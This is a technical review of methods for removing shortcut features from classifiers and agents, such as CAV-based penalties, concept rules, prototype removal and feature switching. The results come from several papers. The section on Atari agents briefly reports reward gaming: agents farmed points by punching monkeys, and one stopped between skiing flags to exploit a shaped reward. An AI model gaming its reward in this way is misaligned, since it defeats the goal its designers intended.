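A late layer may represent a complex artifact better, but choosing one leaves fewer layers to retrain, and the frozen layers below it must already detect other features the network can use. If those layers in the horse network detected the watermark but nothing about the animal, retraining the later layers could not make it recognise horses. When Pahde and colleagues trained only the final fully connected layers, A-ClArC barely helped VGG16 on skin images with a strong artificial artifact. They concluded that this was too little retraining for the network to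 learn another strategy. A developer could unfreeze more layers, but would then have to refit the CAV as the activations change.

The strength of the addition matters because a weak one can leave a difference that the network can use. If real artifact examples average 5 along the CAV and the software moves the others only from 2 to 3.5, the network could learn that values above 4 indicate class A. Moving the others to an average of 5 avoids this if the direction is right. If the CAV points 40 degrees away from the true direction, as in the earlier two-neuron example, an addition of 3 contributes only 2.3 along the true direction and 1.9 along an unrelated one. In Dreyer and colleagues' VGG16 tests, pattern-based CAVs had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change that the artifact caused, compared with less than 0.6 for classifier-based ones.

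Even an accurate CAV can cause problems if the artifact is a valid cue for another class. A timestamp is irrelevant to whether a fish is a tench, but its digits resemble those on a digital clock. A-ClArC adds the timestamp's signal to pictures of every class, so the network also learns not to treat such digits as evidence of a clock. Dreyer and colleagues picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp. After A-ClArC, VGG16's accuracy on ordinary pictures of these classes fell significantly, although the researchers wanted to correct a fault only in "tench".

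## Penalising sensitivity to a concept direction

RR-ClArC can avoid A-ClArC's side effect on digital clocks by limiting the correction to tench. Dreyer and colleagues leave the activations as they are and add a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ (∇h(a(x)) · v)²

Here h is the score that the later layers compute from the activations a(x), v is the artifact's CAV, and λ is the penalty's weight. The dot product is Kim and colleagues' sensitivity S(x). The penalty is positive if a small step along v would raise or lower the score, and training changes the later layers to reduce the penalty. The layers up to and including the CAV's layer stay frozen, as in A-ClArC.

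Penalising sensitivity to a concept direction suits shortcuts that aren't confined to one region of the picture. When the shortcut is raised brightness, an RRR mask has to cover the whole picture, so RRR penalises sensitivity to the bones in an X-ray as well as to the brightness. RR-ClArC needs no mask, and a change to the whole picture can have a direction in the activations just as a watermark can.

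For a network with several classes, the penalty uses a weighted sum of their scores:

(∇[m · h(a(x))] · v)²

The vector m has one entry per class. An entry of 1 for "tench" and 0 for every other class corrects only tench. Setting every entry to 1 includes all classes, but the artifact's effects on different classes can then cancel out. Suppose a step along v raises the horse score at a rate of 2 and lowers the cow score at a rate of 2. With m = (1, 1), these effects sum to zero, so the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore choose 1 or −1 at random for each class and picture. In this example, the penalty is 0 when the two signs match and 4² = 16 when they differ. Each case occurs half the time, so the average penalty is 8, the sum of the squared effects (2² + 2²).

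A-ClArC had lowered VGG16's accuracy on the 20 timestamp-sensitive ImageNet classes. RR-ClArC caused no such drop when Dreyer and colleagues applied it only to the tench class, but when they applied it to all classes, the result was similar to A-ClArC's.

Limiting the correction to one class is less safe when there are only two classes. The prediction then depends on the difference between the two scores, so a network penalised for raising the "horse" score in response to a watermark could lower the "cow" score instead.

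### When the CAV points the wrong way

A linear score shows how much the correction depends on the CAV. Suppose the horse score is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where a₁ records the animal and a₂ the watermark, so its gradient is (w₁, w₂). With weights of (1, 3) and an accurate CAV of (0, 1), the dot product of the gradient and the CAV is 3, and the penalty is its square, 9. Training on the penalty then shrinks only the watermark's weight, and the penalty reaches zero when the weights are (1, 0).

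Now suppose the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), about 37 degrees away from the true watermark direction. The dot product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, so the penalty is again 9, and the error can't be detected from its value. But the penalty now pushes both weights down. On its own, it would take them to (−0.8, 0.6), where the animal counts against "horse" and the watermark still counts for it.

The task loss would counteract this, since the network needs a positive weight on the animal. However, weights of (4, −3) also give a penalty of zero, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. With these weights, the network still uses the watermark, but as evidence against a horse, so a horse with a₁ = 1 would score 4 without the watermark and 1 with it (a₂ = 1).

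Pahde and colleagues show that differences in scale between neurons can tilt a classifier-based CAV even further than unrelated variation such as lighting can. In the lighting example, the classifier gave the two neurons weights of 1 and −0.83. If the first neuron's values were 1,000 times larger, weights of 0.001 and −0.83 would produce the same answers. The CAV would then lie almost entirely along the second neuron, which the watermark doesn't affect, so a penalty along it would barely reduce the model's reliance on the watermark. The difference of means would be (1,000, 0), which still has the right direction.

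Rescaling the neurons before fitting the classifier reduces this problem, but people often skip it. In tests on skin images and hand X-rays, rescaling brought classifier-based CAVs closer to the true direction, but pattern-based CAVs were still closer with every type of rescaling that Pahde and colleagues tried. Classifier-based CAVs also depend on the strength of the classifier's regularisation and, when there are few examples, on the random seed.

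These errors affect the repair. Dreyer and colleagues ran RR-ClArC on VGG16 with several types of CAV. For each of the three artifacts they had inserted, the pattern-based type gave the highest accuracy on images containing that artifact.

A heatmap of the CAV does not reliably show whether its direction is right. For those three artifacts, the heatmaps highlighted the artifact about equally well for every type of CAV, although the classifier-based vectors were much further from the true direction. A better check is to compare the CAV with the change in activations that the artifact causes, as in the earlier tests, but this requires an artifact that someone can insert convincingly. The change also varies between images (a black timestamp on a dark background hardly alters the activations), so even a good CAV matches the average change better than the change for each image.

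### Results on four datasets

Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks on the same datasets for 10 epochs, as in their A-ClArC tests. They had brightened 20% of the X-rays in one age group, hidden a message in 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma images, and put a timestamp on half of the tench photographs. To make the ImageNet networks rely more on the timestamp, they also added it to 0.1% of the images from all classes and labelled those images "tench".

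The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the uncorrected network's accuracy on images with the artifact.

| Artifact | VGG16, RRR | VGG16, RR-ClArC | ResNet-18, RRR | ResNet-18, RR-ClArC | EfficientNet-B0, RRR | EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.0 | 27.9 | 1.6 | 27.9 | 5.3 | 26.0 |
| Hidden message | 7.9 | 22.1 | 4.3 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 12.7 |
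| Timestamp | 6.1 | 19.1 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Collar | 8.4 | 9.8 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 19.3 |

RR-ClArC had its largest lead over RRR on brightness, which no mask can separate from the rest of the image. On collars, which a mask can cover, the two methods differed by at most two points, about the size of the standard errors.

RR-ClArC also beat A-ClArC in all 12 cases, although by less than two points for the timestamp. Dreyer and colleagues state that it outperformed every competitor on images with the artifact, but in their results it tied with P-ClArC at 62.6% for the timestamp in VGG16. For brightness in VGG16, the difference was only 0.3 points.

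On ordinary test images, accuracy fell by one point or less in seven of the 12 cases. The two largest losses were both for EfficientNet-B0, at 5.5 points on skin images and 4.6 points on CelebA. Some loss is likely if the CAV overlaps with useful features, because the penalty then suppresses those too.

The penalty reduced sensitivity along the CAV. For the hidden-message artifact, moving ResNet-18's activations along the CAV raised the melanoma score for 76% of the affected images after training with the penalty, compared with 98% after A-ClArC. A share of 50% would mean no consistent effect. The average size of the effect was about 99% smaller than in the uncorrected network. However, these figures measure sensitivity to the same vector that the penalty used in training, so they can't show whether the network still responds to the artifact in other ways.

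Heatmaps provide a partly independent check. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the heatmap fell from 19.6% to 8.7%, compared with 12.2% after A-ClArC. In EfficientNet-B0, sensitivity along the collar CAV dropped almost to zero, but the collar's share of the heatmap fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. Accuracy on people with collars rose by 19.3 points, so the correction did change the network's behaviour. However, the network may still have used parts of the collar that the CAV didn't represent.

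Like RRR, RR-ClArC can also miss a score that is flat at the training examples but changes between them.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Dreyer and colleagues tried values of λ from 50 to 10¹². As λ increased, accuracy on images with the artifact rose and then fell. The best values for X-rays and faces ranged from 10⁸ to 5 × 10¹¹, depending on the network.

The range is so wide partly because the squared penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a layer's activations become ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller. The network gives the same answers, but its gradient at that layer is ten times smaller, so the penalty is 100 times smaller and λ has to be 100 times larger to have the same effect. The cosine used in Reveal to Revise doesn't depend on this scale. But in Dreyer and colleagues' tests on VGG16, neither the cosine nor the absolute value of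 the dot product did significantly better than the square. Gradients of the raw scores were more stable than those of the log-probabilities, which Ross and colleagues had preferred. The log-probability version failed to remove the ImageNet timestamp effectively.

Delzer and Bender (2026) found RR-ClArC hard to tune. Each epoch took about 10% to 100% longer than in ordinary training, depending on the layer, because computing the penalty requires part of a backward pass. Dreyer and colleagues report a broadly similar increase of 20% for VGG16. Delzer and Bender trained until the average group accuracy on their validation images stopped improving, which took over 200 epochs in some cases with RR-ClArC but never more than 25 with P-ClArC, which they also fine-tuned.

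They searched for λ between 0.1 and 10 million while also varying the layer, the type of CAV and the form of the penalty. Small changes in these settings could change the accuracy drastically. Settings that worked well on one dataset could fail completely on another, even when the two were versions of the same data with the shortcut distributed differently. A developer therefore can't rely on settings copied from a published experiment.

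Choosing among the resulting networks was also difficult, because most of the datasets had only two validation pictures in each rare group. For the faces with watermarks, where SpRAy had put 24 wrong pictures into one of the rare groups, Delzer and Bender found that test accuracy varied widely among the 20 networks with the highest validation accuracy. The top-ranked network improved only slightly on the uncorrected one, but another of the 20 did about as well as the best network trained with the true labels. The CAV was therefore good enough despite the wrong labels, and the main problem was that wrong validation labels led to a poor choice of network. With SpRAy's labels for the ovarian follicles, the choice was no better than picking at random.

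Delzer and Bender used only ResNet-18 and, for most datasets, 800 training images. Larger validation groups would probably make it easier to choose a good network, but developers with few examples of a rare group would have the same difficulty.

### Taking the direction from another network

A network that already relies on a shortcut may not represent it separately from the class. In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) trained a network on digits in which every zero was red. The CAV they fitted for "red" inside that network confused red patches with red zeros, so they took the CAV from DINO, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabelled images.

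The two networks have different activations, so the researchers first train a small translator, an autoencoder, to turn DINO's activations into those of the network under repair. They need only 50 to 150 example images for this, such as coloured patches and random shapes. They then fit a linear classifier to the translated activations to obtain the CAV v and fine-tune with the penalty

L_C = |cos(g, v)|

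where g is a gradient at the chosen layer. The penalty is zero when the gradient is perpendicular to the CAV. Without the absolute value, training could lower the penalty further by pointing the gradient the opposite way, which would create the opposite bias.

For g, Gupta and colleagues use the gradient of a distance instead of the gradient of the class score. They group the activations of each class into K clusters with centres P₁ to P_K and compute, for each picture,

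L_p = (1/K) Σ ‖a(x) − P_k‖²

The gradient of L_p is 2(a(x) − P̄), where P̄ is the mean of the centres. The penalty is therefore large when a picture differs from the average of its class mainly along the CAV. If the average is (2, 1), the picture's activations are (2, 4) and the CAV is (0, 1), the difference is (0, 3) and the penalty reaches its maximum of 1.

The penalty would miss the shortcut if every zero were equally red, because no zero would then differ from its class average along the "red" direction. Real digits contain different amounts of colour because their strokes differ, which may be why the method still helped.

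The researchers tested the method on three sets of digits. In the colour set, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test set inverted the colours. In the texture set, each digit had its own texture in training, and the test set used random textures. The third set was Decoy MNIST, with its grey squares. The table gives test accuracy, and the last column shows the results when an RRR-style penalty on individual pictures is added.

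| Shortcut | No correction | RRR | CDEP | Concept loss, network's own CAV | Concept loss, DINO's CAV | DINO's CAV + picture penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.1% | 0.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Texture | 11.2% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 38.7% | 48.8% | 56.6% |
| Grey square | 52.8% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 98.6% | 99.0% |

RRR and CDEP work well on the grey square, which is separate from the digit. Colour and texture cover the digit itself, so a penalty on those pixels also affects the strokes that show its shape. The concept loss does better on colour and texture, but even with both penalties the classifier still gets about half of the coloured digits wrong.

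Using DINO's CAV in the concept loss raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points, but this gain depends on how well the second network represents the concept. When Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with a small network trained on coloured digits, accuracy on the colour set was 40.5% if 5% of that network's training data had the biased colours and 23.2% if 90% did. Accuracy was higher than 23.2% with no second network at all. A network trained only on grey digits gave 23.6%, because its training data contained no colour.

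They also trained a network to classify gender on faces of young women and old men, then tested it on old women and young men. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The share of images where age had a positive effect on the prediction fell from 0.78 to 0.13, which the researchers call a reduction in sensitivity. But if 0.5 means no consistent effect, as Dreyer and colleagues assume, 0.13 suggests that age now had a negative effect on most predictions. That would be a reversal like the one with weights (4, −3) in the linear example.

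### Concept masks for vision transformers

Dreyer and colleagues corrected only convolutional networks, and Gupta and colleagues used a vision transformer only as the source of the CAV. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) corrects vision transformers, which often depend on background cues. Its concepts are visible parts of the object, such as a bird's wings or long beak, and each has a mask showing where it appears. Fine-tuning rewards the network when its relevance map matches these masks and discourages relevance on the background.

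This is closer to combining HINT with RRR than to penalising a CAV. Elisha and colleagues argue that an outline of the whole bird is too coarse because it doesn't mark which parts define the object, and they report that concept masks improved robustness more than ordinary outlines did. The approach suits shortcuts in the background but helps less with a colour cast, which would also cover the beak and wings.

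## Correcting a model through rules about named concepts

A heatmap can't show which property of a region a network is using, such as the size of ovarian follicles or the colour of a digit. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) trained a small network on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but not in testing. The network scored 100% in training and 23% in testing. It labelled a zero "nine" because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The heatmap covered the digit, which was the correct region, so it didn't show that the network was using colour instead of shape.

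A pixel mask would cover both colour and shape, but the user wants to tell the network "never use colour". Training can enforce that rule only if some part of the model represents colour separately from shape.

### A table between the image and the answer

Stammer and colleagues built a system with two modules. The first, a Slot Attention network, splits an image into objects and fills in a table with one row per object, giving its shape, size, colour, material and position. The second, a Set Transformer, classifies the image from the table alone, and the order of the rows doesn't affect the classification. This design is called neuro-symbolic because it combines neural networks with human-readable symbols.

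To explain a prediction, the software scores each entry of the table with integrated gradients:

e_j = max(0, z_j × ∫₀¹ g_j(αz) dα)

Here z is the table, z_j is one entry, and g_j is the slope of the class score along that entry. As α goes from 0 to 1, the path runs from an empty table to the actual one. (The published formula has "min" instead of "max", but the text describes keeping the positive values.) Suppose the score is the product of the entries for "large" and "gray", and both are 1. The slope along each entry is then α, so each gets an importance of 0.5, and the two add up to the score of 1.

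An entry of 0 always has an importance of 0, so the explanation can show that gray counted towards a class, but not that the absence of gray counted against the class.

### Turning a rule into a mask

Suppose the images in a class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube happens to be gray in every training image. The table below shows part of the cube's row, with invented importance values.

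| Entry | Value | Importance | Marked by "never use gray" | Marked by "use the large cube" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gray | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Metal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user can apply a rule to one image, to every image in a class or to the whole dataset. The software marks an entry if a rule at any of these levels marks it, so one rule can correct thousands of images.

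A rule has to be limited to the classes and concepts for which it is correct. "Never use colour" is right for every coloured digit, but in the scenes that Stammer and colleagues used, the model needs colour to recognise another class, which consists of images with a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. There the user would have to apply the rule only to the first class or forbid only the use of gray.

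The training loss gains a term with two parts:

L_expl = λ Σ r(Vᵢ, hᵢ) + (1 − λ) Σ r(Tᵢ, eᵢ)

For image i, Vᵢ is the user's mask over the pixels and hᵢ is a map of where the important objects are. Tᵢ is the mask over the table, and eᵢ gives the importance of each table entry. The function r measures how far the explanation departs from the feedback, and λ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

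If the user states what the model should use, r is the sum of the squared differences between the mask and the importances. For the cube's row this is 0.9² + 0.9² + 0.7² = 2.11. If the user states what the model should not use, r is the RRR penalty, applied to the gradients at the marked table entries instead of at pixels. Stammer and colleagues corrected only the table explanations in their two-module system because earlier work had already corrected heatmaps.

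### Results on CLEVR-Hans

They tested the method on two sets of computer-generated scenes, CLEVR-Hans3 with 13,500 images in three classes and CLEVR-Hans7 with 31,500 images in seven. In CLEVR-Hans3, the large cube of the first class is always grey in the training and validation images but has a random colour in the test images. The second class needs a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in the training and validation images but not always in the test images. The third class needs blue and yellow spheres and has no shortcut. CLEVR-Hans7 includes these three classes, and four of its seven classes have shortcuts. One of the added classes needs a small cyan object in front of two red objects, and the cyan object is always a cube in training.

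The comparison model was a convolutional network, with and without visual feedback in the form of exact outlines of the relevant objects. The two-module system received the true class rules as feedback. The last column gives the gap between validation and test accuracy, which *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) later used on the same data to measure robustness to shortcuts.

| Dataset | Model | Validation | Test | Gap |
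|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Convolutional | 99.55% | 70.34% | 29.2 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Convolutional, visual feedback | 99.69% | 70.77% | 28.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Two modules | 98.55% | 81.71% | 16.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Two modules, rule feedback | 100.00% | 91.31% | 8.7 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Convolutional | 96.09% | 84.50% | 11.6 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Convolutional, visual feedback | 96.08% | 89.26% | 6.8 |
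| CLEVR-Hans7 | Two modules | 96.88% | 90.97% | 5.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Two modules, rule feedback | 98.76% | 94.96% | 3.8 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, visual feedback moved the heatmaps onto the right objects but hardly changed accuracy, because one of those objects was the gray one. Visual feedback helped more on CLEVR-Hans7. Stammer and colleagues suggest that this dataset is easier from the start because large gray cubes appear on their own in more images of other classes, making gray a weaker cue.

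The table alone raised test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 by 11.4 points, and the feedback added another 9.6. Part of the first gain may come from extra supervision, because Slot Attention had already trained on scenes with labelled objects. The second gain is less impressive than it looks because the simulated user supplied the complete rule for each class. With those rules and an accurate table, a few lines of code could classify the images.

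A more realistic test applied the single rule "never use gray" to all images. Accuracy on the first class rose from 52.98% to 83.50%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. The three classes have the same number of test images, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results also varied a lot between runs.

The feedback also worked less well for classes that depend on counting. On CLEVR-Hans7, it reduced the difference between the model's explanations and the true rules by 54% overall but by only 29% for the two classes that require counting objects with particular attributes. The researchers suspect that the Set Transformer is poor at counting.

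*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) reports that a neuro-symbolic model again did worse on the test images than on the validation images of CLEVR-Hans3 and a modified CLEVR-Hans7. A system that learned explicit rules by argumentation did better on the test images. The paper reports only 48.71% accuracy for an ordinary image network on CLEVR-Hans3, so accuracies from different papers aren't directly comparable.

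### When the table is wrong

A rule about gray works only if the table records gray correctly. When Stammer and colleagues gave the second module the true tables, its test accuracy after feedback was nearly perfect, so most of the remaining errors came from the first module. The first module's task was easy, because it had trained on labelled scenes from the same image generator.

Without such labels, a model can learn wrong concepts that still give the right answers, a fault called a reasoning shortcut. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on pairs of digits labelled only with their sum. It could classify every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2, matching all those labels without learning to recognize digits. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) mentions driving models that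 confuse "pedestrian" with "red light". If a user wrote a rule about red lights for such a model, the rule would act on the wrong concept.

More constraints can remove some of these errors. If a model is trained only on an example in which two concepts add up to 3, it can swap 1 and 2. Adding an example in which the first concept plus itself makes 2 rules out the swap. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes software that lists every wrong mapping the constraints allow, then adds constraints to eliminate them. The problem is harder when the model also learns how concepts lead to labels. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), labelling the concepts helps in this case but doesn't prevent all the errors, and nobody knows whether a stronger remedy exists.

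### Forbidding a learned concept

The table also needs a column for the shortcut. CLEVR-Hans has one for colour, but someone designing a table for the horse library would probably list parts of animals and leave out watermarks. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues point out in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) that the CLEVR-Hans method needs a fixed list of concepts in advance. Their method, ProtoPDebug, corrects networks that learn their concepts from the training images.

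A part-prototype network stores a set of prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training image. It compares every prototype with every patch of a new image:

act = log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

where d is the distance between the prototype and the patch in the network's activations and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, an identical patch scores 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 scores 0.69. The network keeps each prototype's highest score and adds these up with learned weights to get the class scores.

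In the horse network, one prototype might come from the watermark. The user would see it alongside the training images that match it best, and would reject it. ProtoPDebug then cuts out the area responsible for 95% of the match and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, for one class or for all of them. The user can also list good patches to keep. Fine-tuning penalises each class for its closest match to a forbidden patch and rewards it for matching the patches to keep. The forbidden list remains in use, which discourages the network from learning the watermark again.

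Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares at random positions in the training images of three of five bird species. A single correction in ProtoPDebug rejects a square wherever it appears in any image. With one correction per square, ProtoPDebug performed as well on the test images as a network trained without squares. A competing method that penalises prototypes at masked pixels did not reach that level, even with a mask for every training image.

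Correcting the model on images with natural backgrounds took three rounds. After the user rejected a prototype showing tree branches, the network started using a chain to recognize the same species. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. For COVID-19 detection on chest X-rays from other collections, it rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor for a diagnostic tool.

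Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining the whole network after each correction. They keep the prototypes fixed and describe all the sets of final weights whose training loss is close to the best possible. To remove a prototype, they choose a set in which its weight is zero. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove prototypes that focused on coloured squares in a bird classifier. On average, each person removed 80.8 prototypes, and the computation took 2.1 minutes, compared with 93.7 minutes for ProtoPDebug. Validation accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, so the test shows that people could remove the prototypes with little computation, but not that the corrected network generalised better.

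The software blocks any removal that would raise the training loss too much. In a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes, the researchers removed nine that were irrelevant or redundant, and test accuracy went from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software blocked the removal of a tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The researchers present this block as a safeguard, but it may also keep the prototype that most needs removing, because a strong shortcut lowers the training loss too. Accuracy on images from the same collection doesn't show whether a blocked prototype is useful or a shortcut.

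### Why deleting the concept may not be enough

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, work with concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a set of concepts and then classify it from those scores. They argue for retraining after deleting a concept because other concepts may still carry some of its information, and because the model may have relied on it so heavily that the remaining concepts are too weak without it.

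Their method, CBDebug, uses the model's own scores for the rejected concepts as labels for every training image. It then makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled and trains a small classifier to tell the copy from the original. If η is the estimated probability that an example came from the copy, the example's weight in retraining is

u = η / (1 − η)

With an ideal classifier, this weight equals how common the combination of class and concept is after shuffling, divided by how common it was before. In the horse library, marked horses would get a weight of 0.5, unmarked horses 10.5 and unmarked cows 0.525. The weighted totals would be 475, 525 and 525, so a missing watermark would no longer indicate a cow. But the watermark would still appear only on horses, because the library has no marked cows to reweight.

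CBDebug therefore also alters images, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. Enouen and Galhotra report that worst-group accuracy improved by up to 26% over the original model. The method still needs a concept that represents the shortcut and accurate scores for that concept, because scoring errors make the weights wrong.

### Game-playing agents

Concept feedback can also correct agents that learn by trial and error from a reward. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents that play Atari games. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their properties, calculates relations such as distance and speed, and chooses an action with a decision tree that a person can read.

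In Pong, the tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.6%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both the SCoBot and ordinary deep-learning agents fell to the level of random play. The deep agents' heatmaps had not revealed this reliance on the opponent, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

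The correction removed the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden, and it scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before.

Delfosse and colleagues also used named concepts to write extra rewards. In Kangaroo, agents earned more by punching monkeys on the bottom floor than by climbing to rescue the baby kangaroo. Adding a reward for moving towards the baby made them complete the level. Extra rewards can also create new faults. In Skiing, a reward based on the distance to the flags taught the agent to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

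These agents read nearly perfect information about the objects from the game's memory. In a test with 5% of objects missing and random errors in position, versions that used a neural network instead of a tree learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo.

Object lists don't prevent shortcuts by themselves. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) gives the example of Pong, where the opponent's paddle is a legitimate object but still tracks the ball, so someone has to notice the shortcut and remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that masking the input to focus on objects can reduce the Pong shortcut without a full symbolic description.

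Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested SCoBots and other agents on altered versions of 17 games, most of them easier than the originals. In one, all the cars stand still on the road the player has to cross. Every type of agent did significantly worse on the altered games. SCoBots had the smallest drop, at 20%, which suggests that named concepts help but leave other shortcuts in place.

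Delfosse and colleagues themselves chose which concepts to remove, and they simulated the expert's rewards. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that researchers rarely test concept bottlenecks in studies with people, so there is little evidence on whether an ordinary user would spot a fault like the one in Pong.

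## Debugging text classifiers through their explanations

Text classifiers also learn shortcuts. When Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni trained networks to separate discussion posts about atheism from those about Christianity, the networks learned to treat names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider as signs of atheism. Classifiers that predict occupations from biographies use "she" as evidence that a person is a nurse rather than a surgeon. Hate-speech classifiers often label text as hateful just because it mentions "Muslim" or "gay".

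Words are easier to mark than image regions because nobody has to draw an outline, and one list of words can correct a whole dataset. But banning a word can leave substitutes in the text. For example, a biography without "she" may still contain a woman's first name. The banned word may also matter in context. "Muslim" alone is not evidence of hatred, but an insult may count as hate speech because it is aimed at Muslims.

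### What people see and what they change

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, surveyed 15 studies in which people, real or simulated, corrected language models after seeing explanations. The main combinations were these:

| What people see | What they change | How the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the words in one text | Which words should count | Software deletes the bad words from the training texts, or adds altered copies as CAIPI does |
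| The word weights of a simple model | The weights themselves | The new weights take effect without retraining |
| A summary of one learned feature | Whether the model may use it | Software switches the feature off and retrains |
| Training examples that influenced a prediction | Wrong labels | The model retrains on the corrected labels |
| Word replacements that change the answer | Which replacements should make no difference | The training set gains examples with those replacements |
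| Word scores and a prediction | A written rule about how words combine | The rule supplies new labels and a penalty in the loss |

In an early example of the first kind, Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers LIME's word scores for ten predictions on newsgroup posts. They then deleted the words the workers rejected and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier did better on new data after each round.

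Showing influential training examples helps when some labels are wrong, but it helps less against a shortcut because the affected examples are usually labeled correctly. People also find similar training examples harder to understand than keywords or rules.

With a summary of the whole model, people don't have to read explanations one text at a time, but the summary can hide small faults. Explanations of single predictions are more detailed, but many local corrections can add up to a worse model. People tend to correct the few features that surprise them most, and people without training are poor at setting numerical weights. It is therefore safer to ask them a yes-or-no question about a word or feature than to ask for a number.

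Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which way of updating the model suits which task. Five of the 15 studies used the same newsgroup collection, and only two used pretrained language models such as BERT, a 2018 network that developers fine-tune for tasks like classification.

### Switching off learned features

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) asked people to judge a network's learned features instead of its predictions. The networks were small convolutional networks with 30 features, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. For each feature, the software draws a word cloud of the training phrases that activate it, with larger type for stronger activation.

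Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw each cloud and chose the class it fitted, or "it could be either". Ten workers answered each question. If the majority didn't choose the class that the network used the feature for, the software switched the feature off:

p = softmax((W ∘ Q)f + b)

Here f is the vector of feature values, W and b are the final layer's weights and biases, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Q starts as a matrix of ones, and switching off a feature sets its column to zero.

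Suppose a woman's biography has a value of 1 for a "surgery" feature and 2 for a "she" feature. If the features' weights are 1 and −1.5 for "surgeon" and −1 and 1.5 for "nurse", the scores are −2 for "surgeon" and 2 for "nurse". Removing the "she" feature changes the scores to 1 and −1, so the prediction changes from "nurse" to "surgeon".

The software then retrains the final layer on the original data, with the feature detectors frozen. That data still contains the shortcut, so retraining could increase the weight on a remaining feature that mixes gender with occupation.

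A first experiment tested whether workers could judge the word clouds. On networks trained with 500 restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features that workers rated highest lowered the macro F1 score (the average F1 across classes) from 0.732 to 0.676. Switching off the ten rated lowest raised it to 0.743, a gain well within the variation between runs. The method was less reliable for recurrent networks, which read text in sequence, because the word clouds didn't describe their features well.

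The main bias tests used 3,832 training biographies of surgeons and nurses, and 10,144 posts labelled abusive or not. To measure gender bias, the researchers compared error rates:

gap = |e − e_male| + |e − e_female|

where e is the overall error rate and the other two are the rates for texts that mention men or women. If the false-positive rate is 10% overall, 4% for men and 15% for women, the gap is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. The table gives averages over three networks.

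| Task | Who chose the features | Switched off, of 30 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator, stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | Nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive or not | Workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
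| Abusive or not | One annotator, stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The workers' choices more than halved one gap for the biographies but increased both gaps for abusive posts. The workers had instructions not to treat gender as evidence, but they usually kept features that mixed it with something relevant, such as "she supervises nursing students". The single annotator rejected every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word. This reduced the bias in both tasks, but it also discarded real evidence of abuse, and macro F1 fell by four points.

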